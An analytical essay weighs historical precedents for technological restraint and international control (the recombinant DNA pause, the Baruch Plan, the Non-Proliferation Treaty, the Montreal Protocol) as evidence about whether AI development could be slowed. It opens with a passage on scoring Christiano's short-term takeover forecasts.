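Christiano's forecasts are short-term enough to provide some evidence soon. A year without a takeover has a probability of 90 per cent if his estimate of 10 per cent is right, and 99.9 per cent if a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent is right, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Three years without a takeover would favour the sceptic by about two to one, provided that the companies had not taken the steps Christiano asks for. If they had, nobody could score his three-year forecast of 50 per cent, and it should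 not be counted as a failed prediction of doom.

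## Judging precedents for restraint and international control

People who disagree about whether companies or governments could slow AI down often argue from history. Optimists cite technologies that countries have banned, delayed or jointly controlled, while pessimists cite arms races and broken treaties.

### Lists of restrained technologies

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed about ten kinds of technology that people have held back, in reply to some people who worry about AI but regard slowing a technology as radical and unheard-of. She included technologies that she guessed were valuable and whose research or adoption looked drastically slower than it could be because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. She also notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from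 the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease kills 500,000 people worldwide every year.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, used a looser rule in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, and included technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, for almost any reason. His examples include a 250-year firearms ban in Japan, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In an online comment, Maas said his full survey had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed investigation.

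Both lists refute the claim that restraint is unheard of, which was Grace's main target. But their cases were chosen by outcome, so they can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Sceptics list failed attempts instead, including Catholic monarchies' efforts to control the printing press and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated.

Maas thinks that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget those that they didn't. That may well be true, but he still needs to count the cases where restraint failed. He also has to establish why each technology stalled, because dropping a technology that worked badly is no evidence that people will give up one that works well. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but one reader suggested that weak batteries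 were the real reason. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, yet the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before countries signed the treaty against weather warfare.

The table sorts eight cases from the two lists. The entries are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them.

| Technology | Profitable | Useful in war | Easy to detect | Result |
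|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Slowed |
| Genetically modified food | Yes | No | Yes | Slowed in some countries |
| Strep A vaccine trials | Probably | No | Yes | Delayed about 30 years |
| Human cloning | Slightly | No | No | No known births |
| Biological weapons | No | Doubtful | No | Banned, but some states cheated |
| New national nuclear arsenals | No | Yes | Partly | Most programmes stopped |
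| Nuclear-powered aircraft | No | Slightly | Yes | Stopped |
| 10-gigaton bomb | No | Doubtful | Yes | Never built |

Countries slowed the most profitable technologies but did not stop them. The ones they stopped made little or no money, and several were of doubtful use in war. Advanced AI is both profitable and useful in war, and only partly easy to detect, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. None of the eight cases has this combination. Maas similarly thinks past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it, and he finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

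### The pause on recombinant DNA

People who want AI researchers to agree on a pause often cite the Asilomar conference. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared this could create microbes that cause cancer, and in 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should resume under restrictions, which then became part of US guidelines.

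In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) treats this as a success. He quotes Paul Berg, who led the call for the pause, as saying that researchers in universities and industry universally observed it. This is an organiser's testimony rather than an audit. The pause also lasted only about seven months. No one can show that it prevented a disaster, because the hazards turned out to be much smaller than feared, and US officials relaxed the rules within a few years.

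Vermeer compares Asilomar with a later case from the same field. In 2015 scientists asked for a moratorium on making heritable changes to the genes of human embryos. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known of his work and not stopped it. Vermeer suggests that the Asilomar pause held because a small community agreed on a narrow question of safety, while embryo editing raised ethical questions, involved more people and had greater commercial value. The comparison is more informative than Asilomar alone, but two cases are too few to determine which difference mattered most.

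AI researchers resemble the biologists of 1974 in warning about their own work. But most of those biologists worked in universities and depended on public grants. Genentech, which commercialized the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI companies, by contrast, already have investors, customers and rivals. The signatories of a 2023 open letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but Vermeer writes that even many of them ignored it. He expects any AI moratorium to fail unless people first agree on the risks, but thinks an alarming incident could change this.

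### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known failed attempt at international control is the Baruch Plan. In March 1946 a US government committee proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan that June, added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

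Advocates of AI agreements draw different lessons from this. The campaign group ControlAI concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, so an AI agreement should make doing so politically easier. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that partial measures may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

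Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that the whole episode is in some ways a single observation. They therefore study how people behaved rather than relying on the outcome. By their account, the plan faced several serious obstacles:

- Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors.
- Many American officials wanted the bomb as a deterrent and expected to keep their lead for years.
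- Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to the Soviet Union a threat to its survival.
- Whichever side had to act first would be at a disadvantage if the other then backed out.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that the plan would probably have failed even without some of these problems. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any one problem, and also about how often international control fails. Even if someone had picked the case at random, one failure would favour a 5 per cent success rate over a 40 per cent rate by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. The episode shows that a government with a monopoly on a weapon can officially propose to give it up, although Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda.

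Many of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI make AI harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, AI already has uses throughout the economy, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being an advantage. Other differences favor control. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests.

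Later nuclear agreements achieved more because they were less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received access to nuclear power. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever built one, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a body like the IAEA for AI.

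The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the actual number of nuclear-armed countries can't all be credited to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His forecast may have been too high anyway, and some countries gave up the bomb because an ally protected them. The treaty also let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, so it is a good precedent for leading countries that want to stop others from catching up, but a poor one for asking the leaders themselves to slow down.

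Nuclear inspectors could track uranium and plutonium, which are physical materials. For AI the nearest equivalent is advanced chips, but these have many ordinary uses, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. Vermeer cites encryption as a warning. The US government classed it as a munition and tried to keep it from spreading abroad. The controls probably slowed its spread, but determined users still got it, American software firms lost sales, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions soon after a critical report in 1996. The weakened products made for export left security flaws that experts were still finding decades later.

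The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. A treaty that took that long now would be too slow if Christiano's view of the next three years is right.

### The Montreal Protocol

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. The protocol, signed in 1987, restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The speaker claims only that similar things "have been done before to some extent", and warns the audience not to conclude that a treaty on superintelligence would be normal or easy.

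The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful of these precedents. Its first version only required rich countries to halve their CFC production, but governments soon tightened it to require a complete phase-out. Rich countries had ended almost all production by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010.

Several conditions helped the Montreal Protocol work. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so governments were responding to measured damage. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support limits in 1986 as it developed substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Monitoring stations could detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, which they later traced largely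 to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

AI shares one of these conditions, since only a few companies make the most advanced models and chips. The other conditions are harder to reproduce. A refrigerator with a safer gas keeps food just as cold, but a less capable AI system is not a full substitute for a more capable one. Nobody has a global instrument that detects a forbidden training run. The reward for cheating could also be greater, because a country that secretly made CFCs gained cheaper refrigerators, while one that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage. The precedent would fit better if researchers developed equally capable but safer AI, since companies could then switch as DuPont did.

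### How the definition of success changes the rate

The class below is only an illustration. It covers attempts since 1945 to get the whole world to hold back a specific technology other than AI. It includes every such attempt named by Grace, Maas, Vermeer, or Zaidi and Dafoe, or in the treaty talk, and counts repeated appeals for the same restriction once. It excludes projects that a country dropped on its own, controls that one country imposed, and treaties that limit only the testing of a weapon.

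"Full ban" means the restriction is still in force and nobody is publicly known to have broken it. "Ten-year delay" means the restricted activity was rare, or much rarer than before, ten years later. "Partial compliance" means most of the people or countries concerned held back for at least a few months.

| Attempt | Full ban | Ten-year delay | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | No |
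| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | No | No | Yes |
| Weather warfare, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Inherited gene editing, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Success rate** | **11–22%** | **78%** | **89%** |

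A sceptic could cite the first rate and an advocate the last, using the same nine cases. The rates also depend on how each case is coded. Vermeer counts human cloning as a failure of international governance, while Grace lists it as a technology that countries have barely pursued. The United Nations declaration on human cloning is vague and not binding, and researchers have cloned human embryos, but no cloned baby has been confirmed.

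None of these figures is a usable base rate for AI. The 95 per cent interval for the ten-year delay runs from about 45 to 94 per cent, and the true rate is probably lower than 78 per cent, because most of the sources were searches for examples of restraint. The table shows whether people held back, but not whether the agreement was the reason. None of the nine technologies was both highly profitable and militarily important. Encryption was both, but the rule excludes it because the United States largely acted alone.

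The right definition of success depends on what the restraint is for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A delay is enough for that purpose, and some cheating may be tolerable if the cheaters are far behind. Someone who believes that a single secret project could cause a catastrophe needs a full ban, and full bans have a much worse record.

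### Precedents in the debate of 2026

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, predicts that China would agree to AI arms control and then cheat. NIPP (2026) bases this prediction partly on Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Both countries did cheat, but NIPP chose them for that reason, so they can't show how often countries cheat on arms control agreements.

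Even the Soviet record is mixed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of the biological weapons convention, which had no inspections, but it also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty that allowed American inspections. Inspections may help, though they did not prevent Germany from evading Versailles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) takes a more balanced approach, examining non-compliance alongside the powers and structure of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements.

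NIPP's stronger objection identifies a difference that would affect the outcome, which is that arms control relies on counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. Negotiators could respond by limiting only activities that outsiders can observe, as they did with nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) opens with the dispute over inspections that blocked a complete test ban in early 1963. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. A similar AI agreement might cover very large data centres but miss smaller ones.

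The United States and China have so far taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The history of cheating has little bearing on a hotline, which doesn't forbid anything. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. A list of past bans would therefore answer only part of his argument.

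Amodei does use a precedent for the part of his plan that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. In September he pointed out that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff, and in November he included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation. The example shows that a private industry can operate with outsiders working inside its companies, but not that they will notice the danger in time, since American supervisors had staff inside the largest banks before the financial crisis of 2008. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, while evaluators that a company invites have only the access it gives them.

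*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 AI company employees, asks the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It cites no precedent, and its request depends less on history. Broken treaties don't refute it, because they are also a reason to develop better ways of checking compliance. Critics would have to argue that the tools can't work, or that having the option to slow down would do more harm than good.
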